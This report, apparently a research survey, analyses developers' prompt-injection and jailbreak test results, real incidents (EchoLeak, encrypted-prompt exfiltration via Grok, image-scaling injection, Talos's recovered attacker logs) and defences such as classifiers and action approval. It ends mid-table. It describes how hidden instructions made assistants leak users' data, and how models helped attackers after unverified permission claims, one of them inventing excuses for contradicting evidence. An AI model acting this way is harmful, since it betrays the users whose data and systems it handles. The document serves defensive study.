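Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 shows that the app's instructions greatly reduce harmful answers. The model gave harmful answers to 5.3% of harmful single-turn requests through the API and 0.5% in the app. Needless refusals rose from zero through the API to only 0.34% in the app. Programmers who build on the API therefore start with weaker safeguards unless they write their own safety instructions, which Anthropic encourages. Both tests left out some of the safeguards Anthropic runs in its products, such as real-time monitoring.

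On the API, Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 mostly because of its answers to questions about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and many that it counted as failures actively discouraged drug use.

The gap between the API and the app is wider in multi-turn conversations. To test these, Anthropic had an older Claude model play a user with a written persona and goals. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

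| Fable 5.1, share passed | Single turn, API | Single turn, app | Multi-turn, API | Multi-turn, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 99.9% | 99.98% | 84% | 100% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 100% | 60% | 94% |

The multi-turn scores are lower partly because a single bad reply fails the whole conversation. A model with an independent 95% chance of replying well each time would pass a ten-reply conversation only about 60% of the time. The multi-turn test for suicide and self-harm also checks whether replies are supportive, so a model can fail it without giving dangerous help. Fable 5.1's score of 60% has a margin of error of 14 points either way, which is too wide to separate it from Mythos 5 at 54% or Opus 5 at 69%.

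Some of the weakness is real, however. Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted. It also sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, a fault that single-turn tests cannot detect.

### Prompt injection from February to July

Anthropic's prompt-injection results differ even more between settings. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reportedly resisted every attack in a constrained coding test. In computer use, a single attempt reportedly succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Those shares would match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic used in later computer-use tests.

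The July card compares four newer models in coding, computer use and browser use. In the first two settings, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, made 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models could reason before acting, and the first three columns exclude Anthropic's extra safeguards.

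| Attack success rate | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Browser with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% |

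The results for Mythos 5 show most clearly why the split by setting matters. In June, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. It also did well in the July coding and computer-use tests, but in the browser it was nearly as vulnerable as Opus 4.8.

In coding, 0.56% of attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but about a third of the scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to succeed, about two thirds of the scenarios would have had one, so the successes were concentrated in scenarios that were easier to attack.

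With reasoning switched off, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 rose from 7.0% to 17.4% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

The browser and coding tests used different attacks, which may explain some of the difference between a 0.45% rate and a 29.7% rate. The browser test consists of high-quality attacks in environments that Anthropic chose so that the model would always encounter the attacks. The coding attacker was trained against earlier models and then run unchanged on the new ones. The table therefore doesn't show that browsers are always the most dangerous setting.

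### What zero successes in the browser means

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of 129 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. In auto mode, an attack has to get past both probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier, which blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true share that an attacker could break might be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence), if those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones. That limit applies only to attacks of the same kind. In the September card, which uses 110 browser scenarios, Anthropic describes the attacks as developed against Opus 4.7 and then applied to newer models. Again, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5.1 with auto mode, but the test does not show what would happen if an attacker could study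 auto mode and revise each attempt.

Anthropic also gives no browser results for the probes alone, though people use that configuration. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off. The results cover only tests with no extra safeguards and tests with auto mode.

### A safeguard that passed attacks to a weaker model

Anthropic's September tests were the first to include the safeguard that diverts risky biology queries and requests related to cyberattacks to an older, less capable model. This fallback can expose users to prompt injection, because the older model may be easier to manipulate.

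In the coding test, Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 0.45% in July. Fable 5, which has the same underlying model but stricter misuse safeguards, had a rate of 9.70% in September, in a test with the same number of scenarios and attempts. Opus 4.8 handled 99% of the Fable 5 requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 had an overall rate of 9.26%, and Opus 4.8 handled 95% of its requests. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

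The safeguard had in effect created a new weakest path. The probes lowered Fable 5.1's rate to 2.05%, and Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact. The same problem appeared in the browser test without auto mode. About 16% of Fable 5.1's attempts there involved a fallback, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. This implies an attack success rate of roughly 12% with a fallback and 1% without one. All the successful attacks were in scenarios that Anthropic rated low in severity.

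The zero recorded for Fable 5.1's own answers in coding covers only the requests that the classifier let through to the model. Attacks that triggered the classifier went to Opus 4.8, so the test does not show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

Fallbacks may also explain why Opus 5 looked less robust in the September card than in the July card. Its attack success rate in coding rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, but Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5.

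### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

Gray Swan then developed a stronger version of its coding attacker, with longer training and more varied attacks. Anthropic reports results for both versions on the same 40 scenarios, again with 200 attempts per scenario.

| Attack success rate in coding | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |
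| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |

The rate for Opus 5 rose from under 3% to over 90%, although the model and the scenarios had not changed. Opus 5 also fell from second place to last among the four models. The low rate in July therefore reflected that attacker's limits as much as the model's strength.

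All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 again came through the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of requests. That implies nearly nine in ten of the attacks that reached Opus 4.8 succeeded. No attacks succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, some attacks did succeed against the models themselves.

The probes cut the rate for Opus 5 by four fifths but helped Sonnet 5 much less. With probes, an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in every scenario. Probes alone may therefore be much better at stopping an occasional attack than a persistent one.

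Anthropic considers these conditions far more favourable to the attacker than real ones. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, while real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up and risk detection if they keep trying. These are good reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast for ordinary use. But the test shows that a rate that is low against one attacker can be much higher against another. Anthropic plans to use the stronger version as its main coding test from now on.

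In computer use, the original kind of test still gave low success rates, with only 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeding. The September card has no computer-use result for an attacker strengthened in the same way, so computer use may look safer than coding partly because the attacks were weaker.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is a shared test, which makes it easier to compare companies. Gray Swan, several AI developers and two government bodies (Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) developed it together. It replaced an earlier benchmark in Anthropic's cards because Claude models had scored close to perfect on the old one.

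The benchmark came from public competitions in which people tried to plant instructions that would make leading models do serious harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. After removing duplicates, its makers kept attacks that worked on many models and used them to test other models in coding, tool use and computer use.

Anthropic's July card used a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

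| Model | Developer | Attack success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The large gaps between companies suggest that Claude has a real lead in resisting these attacks. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5 did. The protections may have differed, since the Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, with or without such safeguards. Any effect of this difference would probably have favored Claude's competitors.

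By September, the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5, more than double the model's July figure. The new scenarios and attacks may have been harder. The protection had also changed, because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its misuse classifiers on. The lead over other companies' models also depended on the benchmark version. The best of those models was now Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, about twice the rate for Opus 5. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

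Fable 5.1 had the best result, with an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. The rate was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. In Gray Swan's adaptive tests, however, Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in coding, and almost no attacks succeeded in computer use. The most vulnerable setting therefore depends on the attacks as well as the product.

Fallbacks did not raise Fable 5.1's attack success rate on this benchmark either. The rate was 0.06% when the fallback model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. Testing with this fixed set alone would not have revealed the problem in the other coding tests.

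The choice of models and scenarios can also distort a comparison. Models that were targets in the competitions tend to do worse, because people designed attacks for them. Anthropic warned in July that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable for this reason, and in September it excluded all such models. Qwen 3.8 was not tested on computer use, so its score leaves out the setting in which Fable 5.1 did worst.

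Low success rates still matter when an attacker can reach many people with little effort. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, each summarised by an agent. If each copy had a 0.1% chance of success, the rate for a single attempt against Fable 5.1, the attacker would expect to compromise one inbox.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra, *Safety overview* (2026), is much less specific. It describes Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The jailbreak claim also covers longer conversations and longer series of actions by an agent. OpenAI bases the jailbreak claim on offline tests, internal and external attempts to break the safeguards, and repeated tests of jailbreaks found earlier.

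The overview gives no attack success rates and refers readers to the full system card. It only compares the model with an older one, so its claims don't show how much risk remains. A fall from 40% to 20% and a fall from 2% to 1% would both halve the rate, but the first would leave users at much greater risk. The claim about longer trajectories would be easier to judge if OpenAI gave the attack success rate at several lengths, with the same number of attempts at each.

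OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely when it works as an agent, and that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Astra's safeguards may therefore differ between users, so a test from an ordinary account would not necessarily show how it treats a flagged user, or vice versa.

The scores for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark allow a rough comparison with Claude, although both appear in a competitor's documents. They are overall scores, so they don't show whether either model is much weaker in one setting, as Mythos 5 was in the browser.

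More detailed disclosure can make a company look worse. In its September card, Anthropic disclosed the fallback problem, the success of the stronger attacker and an error in earlier tests. Gray Swan had labelled some runs as having no reasoning when the models had been reasoning. The corrected attack success rate for Opus 5 without reasoning in computer use was 3.57%, compared with 0.39% in the July card. A less detailed report would have omitted these bad results, but its readers would have had no way to find the mistake.

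Anthropic's own figures also go out of date quickly. It released Fable 5.2 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection among the subjects of the new model's card. The September results may not apply to that model, particularly if Anthropic has changed which older model handles the fallbacks.

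## Incident reports and records of real attacks

Developers' tests measure how well a product resists attacks that the testers chose. Incident reports describe what went wrong in products already in use, and a few document real harm. Many of the best-known reports, however, describe demonstrations in which security researchers attacked a product to show that it was possible.

### Long conversations without an attacker

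Safeguards can weaken even when nobody is trying to get past them. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), a statement about people who turn to ChatGPT in a mental health crisis, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT properly gives a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but much later in the same conversation it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

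The experiments on length found that guard models miss more as texts get longer, but they did not test main models. OpenAI reported both that its model's own safeguards had weakened in long conversations and that a classifier had let some harmful content through because it underestimated how serious the content was. The company promised to improve both the model and the classifier, and to look for ways to keep safeguards working across separate conversations. It did not say how long a conversation has to be before the model's safeguards weaken, or how often this happens.

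The family of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The suit, Raine v. OpenAI, alleges wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In its statement, OpenAI mentions recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, but it names none and does not attribute any death to a weakened safeguard. The statement is therefore good evidence that the weakness exists, but it does not establish what part ChatGPT played in this death.

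Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models remained over 95% reliable in a new test of difficult long conversations based on real-world scenarios. In a separate test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated the new GPT-5 model 91% compliant with the desired behaviour, up from 77% for the previous version.

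OpenAI picked these conversations because models were likely to fail in them, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Some of the remaining errors may be matters of opinion, since the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed a related gap, in which a request can look harmless on its own but not alongside what the same person wrote in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short factual notes that carry such context from one conversation to the next. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.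 Accuracy matters because an inaccurate note could make ChatGPT wrongly suspicious of a user.

The same update increased safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If these are relative changes, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, two in five of the hard test conversations would still lack the intended response.

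### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on the source of the text Copilot read. Copilot is an assistant that can search a worker's emails, documents and chats. Researchers at the security startup Aim Security found that instructions hidden in a stranger's email could make Copilot collect private information and send it out. The worker did not have to click on anything, because Copilot read the email in the background.

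Copilot's existing protections, meant to limit users to their own files, did not help here because Copilot was using the worker's own access on behalf of someone else. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes Aim cofounder Adir Gruss, who blames the fact that agents process trusted and untrusted data together. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre identified the same cause for prompt injection in general.

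GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reproduces the short official record of a flaw catalogued internationally as CVE-2025-32711. In that record, Microsoft describes the flaw as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft's rating is higher because it includes effects beyond the flawed component and a small risk that an attacker could alter data.

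Nobody has publicly documented a victim. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed the flaw's exploitation as "none" in June 2025, although it judged that attackers could automate the attack. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Microsoft is in the best position to know, because Copilot runs on its servers. Its customers would have found an attack hard to spot, because Copilot could conceal where the instructions had come from.

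Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw, which Aim reported after finding it in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, discovered further problems in May and had finished by the time Aim published in June. Customers did not need to install anything. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for a repair of this kind. He attributed the delay partly to Microsoft having to find the right teams and explain a new type of flaw to them. He also said that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points before Aim found a way through. Aim sells protection against attacks on agents, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft's own severity rating supports Aim's view of this flaw.

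In August 2026, after the EchoLeak fix, other researchers described a new attack that made Copilot disclose a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

### Content that becomes readable after the check

The same month, the security company Adversa AI reported that encrypted harmful text could get past safeguards in xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini. The filter examined the text before the model decrypted it with its own tools, so the filter found nothing to block. This was a parser differential because, in Adversa's tests, the main system could decode text that the filter could not. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had earlier found that two older guard models caught almost no harmful requests written in true ciphers.

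SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) describes two demonstrations with different consequences. The Grok demonstration was a prompt injection against an unsuspecting user. The user asked Grok to examine a web page that contained the harmful text, and Grok sent private data from the user's session to an outside server without asking for confirmation. The Gemini demonstration was a jailbreak in which the user supplied the text and obtained an answer that Gemini's filters would normally suppress.

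Part of this difference comes from a limit on Gemini's tools. The Grok attack does not work on Gemini because the Python tool in Gemini's public chat cannot contact outside websites, as one of the researchers explained in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* (2026). Gemini's filters missed the harmful text, but the attack still could not send out the user's data by that route. A guard model that checked the tool's output before the main model read it might have caught the text in both products, because the text was readable by then.

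Adversa told xAI about the weakness on 3 June and tried again on 4 and 10 August. SecurityWeek reports that Adversa had received no response, while The Register reports that xAI had acknowledged the first message without saying when it would fix the problem. Grok was still disclosing data when Ars Technica published its article on 20 August.

Adversa could not report the Gemini weakness through Google's disclosure programme because it does not cover jailbreaks. Even so, the attack succeeded less often by August, though Adversa did not know whether Google had updated a filter, changed the model or done both.

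The image a model receives can also differ from the one a person sees. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that some products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, and that text invisible in the original can appear in the smaller copy. In one demonstration, which depended on a setting that let the tool act without the user's approval, Google's Gemini command-line tool sent out a user's calendar data after processing such a picture. Trail of Bits recommended that products show people exactly the picture the model receives. Li's Prism addresses the same mismatch in office documents, but on the model's side.

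### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

People can disagree about whether a safeguard has failed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives.

Anthropic disputed this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said the method got the model to continue after it had refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. Its strongest protections are classifiers that run separately from the model and stay on even when a user overcomes the model's refusals. Anthropic also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found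 no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) gives a different account, stating without qualification that somebody bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Outsiders have little evidence to settle the disagreement. Screenshots do not prove which model wrote an answer, especially when Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, and only Anthropic can search its usage records.

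Researchers at Amazon reported a separate finding that did involve the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

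The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon method had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers block as a precaution. It still trained a new classifier, which stops the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

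The number of bypasses in these two episodes depends on what counts as one.

| Definition of a bypass | Pliny's posts | Amazon's method |
|---|---|---|
| The model continues after refusing | Yes, for answers that came from Fable 5 | Not part of the dispute |
| A classifier lets through something it should block | No, according to Anthropic | Yes |
| The model gives dangerous help that other models cannot | No, according to Anthropic | No, according to Anthropic |

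A newspaper using the definition in the first row and a developer using the one in the last could both describe the same screenshots accurately and reach opposite conclusions. Attack success rates can cause the same confusion, so reports of them should state which safeguard the attack had to defeat and what output counted as success.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that involve cybersecurity, with advice from partners including other AI developers. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and combines scores for four questions:

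- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the scoring stops at level 0. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw before then would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The severity of a bypass can therefore change even when the model's behavior stays the same.

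This scale is useful for deciding how urgently to respond. It is less useful for learning whether a safeguard works, because a classifier that misses a request it should block has failed even if another model would have answered the request. The scale also favours the developer in one respect, because more failures of a strong model's safeguards will count as harmless as weaker models improve. Anthropic allows reviewers to raise a score but not to lower it.

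### What attackers' own records contain

Researchers who demonstrate an attack often look for something new, so their reports may give a poor picture of what criminals do. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, instead analyses prompt histories and other files left by people using AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The users had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

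Talos found that most of the time, a user claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Some users also spread a project over several sessions so that each part looked harmless, as Glukhov and colleagues had predicted in their argument about filters. The cases vary widely in what the model did and what resulted.

| Case | What the model did | Result in the recovered files |
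|---|---|---|
| Tool for flooding networks with traffic | Built a basic version, then objected repeatedly | The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| Bulk email to old addresses | Objected, then accepted an unverified claim about where the addresses came from | The system sent real messages to test which addresses still worked |
| Theft of passwords and keys from websites | No conversation survives | Stolen files appear to come from 54 targets |
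| Attacks on Telegram apps | Refused, so the user changed to an uncensored model | The agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users |
| Security testing by a Brazilian user | Refused some requests but accepted others after a short claim of ownership | About 1.9 million password guesses, none successful |
| Unauthorised viewing of live cameras | Took more than 4,200 actions with tools | Access to several recordings, but a failed attempt to take over a server |
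| Cryptocurrency mining on other people's machines | Helped run servers, with no proven link to the mining tools | Up to 582 machines connected |

Several of these cases involve real harm, unlike EchoLeak and the Grok demonstration. They also show that attackers do not always look for an unusual kind of input. The bulk emailer used ordinary text, and the model first described the scheme as close to phishing. After the user claimed that the recipients were former customers, the model reversed its judgement and invented an explanation for evidence that contradicted the claim. It had interpreted the request correctly but had no way to check whether the user was telling the truth.

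Better refusal training in rare languages or a better image filter would not have solved this. A security tester may need the same help as a criminal, and it is often impossible to tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic accepts this limit for tasks it calls high-risk dual use, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in, and intends Fable 5's classifiers to block them for everyone until it can limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. Its cybersecurity classifiers also do not cover cryptocurrency wallet theft or most fraud, although separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects. A product with strong protection against malware could therefore still help with a scam.

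The Telegram case shows a limit to what any one developer can do. The first model's refusal delayed the attacker, who then got the help from a model in another product with weaker safeguards.

### How far the Talos findings reach

Cisco Talos describes its collection as significant but gives no number of users, sessions or requests, and no refusal rate. Its statement that safeguards "did not provide much protection" is therefore a judgement about the cases it read. In several of those cases, however, the model often demanded proof of permission, and it refused to run one attack on a live website without written authorisation.

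Some of the compliance was also appropriate. One user seemed to be a legitimate researcher with a real contract, whose instructions listed which systems could and could not be tested. The model helped produce more than 40 findings. Counting every completed hacking task as a failed safeguard would wrongly include this case.

The way Talos obtained the files probably affects the results too. People who leave their records exposed may be less careful than other attackers, and less likely to use sophisticated methods. All the named tools are for programming, so the files contain little information about attacks through photographs, voice messages or ordinary chat apps. People who gave up after a first refusal may also have left less material behind. Many attackers in this collection succeeded, and none used advanced encoding, but such attacks may be more common elsewhere.

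### Why incident counts are not attack rates

A single well-documented case can establish that an attack path was open in a particular product at a particular time. EchoLeak did this for emails in Copilot, and Microsoft confirmed it. A case can also reveal a cause that a test would have missed, or show how long a repair took. Records as full as the bulk emailer's can even show the point at which a safeguard failed.

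A rate needs the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and incident reports rarely include it. They also contain only the successes that somebody noticed and chose to publish. If attackers make *n* attempts on one kind of input, each with probability *p* of success, and a share *r* of the successes becomes public, the expected number of reports is

*n* × *p* × *r*.

Suppose attackers make 2 million attempts with images, of which 0.01% succeed, and 10% of the successes become public. That gives 20 reports. With sound recordings, they make 100,000 attempts, 0.1% succeed and 5% of the successes become public, which gives 5 reports. Images would then seem four times as dangerous, although each attempt with sound is ten times as likely to succeed. (All these numbers are invented.)

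How much becomes public depends on rules and incentives as well as on attackers. Aim kept EchoLeak private until Microsoft had fixed it. Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, while Anthropic opened a programme in mid-2026 that invites reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. A later rise in reports about Anthropic's models could just mean that more people were looking and had somewhere to send their results.

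Databases can add errors of their own. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, classifies the Grok finding as an incident with "actual and ongoing" harm. Software generated the entry's summary and classification. The press reports describe a demonstration by researchers and identify no victim, so counting such entries as injuries would overstate the harm, although there may have been victims the reports did not identify.

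A developer that can examine all its traffic is better placed to estimate frequencies. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter the figure considerably. The estimate does not measure how often ChatGPT's safeguards fail in such conversations. OpenAI also reported that responses falling short of its standards on self-harm and suicide had become about 65% less common, but it did not publish the failure rate before or after the change.

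## Tests of remedies

A repair has to match the cause of the failure. If a guard model and the main model process an input differently, the developer can give both the same version. If the guard is less capable than the main model, the developer can give it more information, such as the main model's reply or activations. If no check on a channel is reliable, the developer can limit what text from that channel can make the system do. Researchers have tested all of these repairs, and each one causes false positives, adds delay, costs money or makes the system less useful.

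### Converting text to a canonical form

Many characters have more than one digital form. For example, é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent, and both look the same on a screen. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how models divide text into tokens, describes the standard conversions that give such letters one form. A guard that checks only converted text doesn't have to learn every variant.

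Conversion can also change a text's meaning. One of the standard forms turns a raised ² into an ordinary 2, so 5² (25) becomes 52. Some developers also strip accents, which makes the French words *pêcher* (to fish) and *pécher* (to sin) identical.

The effect of these errors depends on which model receives the converted text. If only the guard receives it, the guard reads 52 while the main model reads 5², so the conversion creates the kind of mismatch it was meant to remove. If both receive it, they read the same text, but the user may get an answer about the wrong number. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the original and the converted text and recording whatever the conversion removed.

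*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) tested conversion in a related task, detecting text written by AI. Its software replaces look-alike letters and removes invisible characters and accents. Converting the texts the detector had to judge worked well and took almost no extra time. Converting the training texts as well was a mistake, because it removed the altered examples from which the detector had learned to handle alterations.

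*Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a guard that uses English as a canonical form, translating prompts from more than 100 languages before checking them. This depends on accurate translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found a mistranslation that turned stealing a car into warming it. A prompt mistranslated this way would get past the guard, and the main model would then read the original. Giving the main model only the English version would prevent this, but speakers of other languages would then depend on the translator for every answer.

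Li's Prism could rely on the published standard for Office files. Free text has no such standard, so a developer has to test each conversion to see what meaning is lost.

### Approving the exact action that will run

An agent's actions are easier to convert than its inputs, because a tool call has fixed fields such as a recipient and an amount. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, use this to make sure that the action a system approves is the one it carries out. In their example, an agent reads an invoice and emails it to an approver:

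1. The agent proposes the email. Software outside the model adds the user's identity and writes out every field that matters, including the recipient and the version of the invoice, in a fixed format.
2. A policy program approves or rejects this exact request. The system ties the approval to a short code, *h* = HMAC(*k*, Canon(*ρ*)), where *ρ* is the request, Canon puts it in the fixed format, and HMAC is a standard function that computes the code with a secret key *k*.
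3. Only one program can send email. It computes the code again from the request it is about to carry out. If anything has changed the recipient since the approval, the codes differ and the program refuses.

Android's verifier and loader lacked this kind of link, so the phone could check one file and run another.

Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections. The attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6% over 629 attacks, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. SecureClaw also keeps private data out of the model's context, so these results do not isolate the effect of the approval step. The code cannot show that an action is wise, so the system will carry out a bad action if the policy is broad enough to allow it.

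### Judging the question and the answer together

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on artificial examples, which other models write from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one guard for the user's input and another for the model's output. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

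The output guard checked the reply without the prompt, so it could miss replies that look harmless on their own but not alongside the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the prompt first and then evaluates the reply, as the model writes it, in the context of the whole conversation.

Running a capable guard on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so they also built a cascade. A classifier that needs less compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a better one, which makes the final decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because they lead only to a second check. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

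The latest version replaces the cheap classifier with an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe has little left to do. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activations *x* by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and turns the result into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*).

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one mid-sized open model, running the probe takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate guard model. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also judges the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

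Paid testers looked for jailbreaks that worked across eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
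|---|---|---|---|
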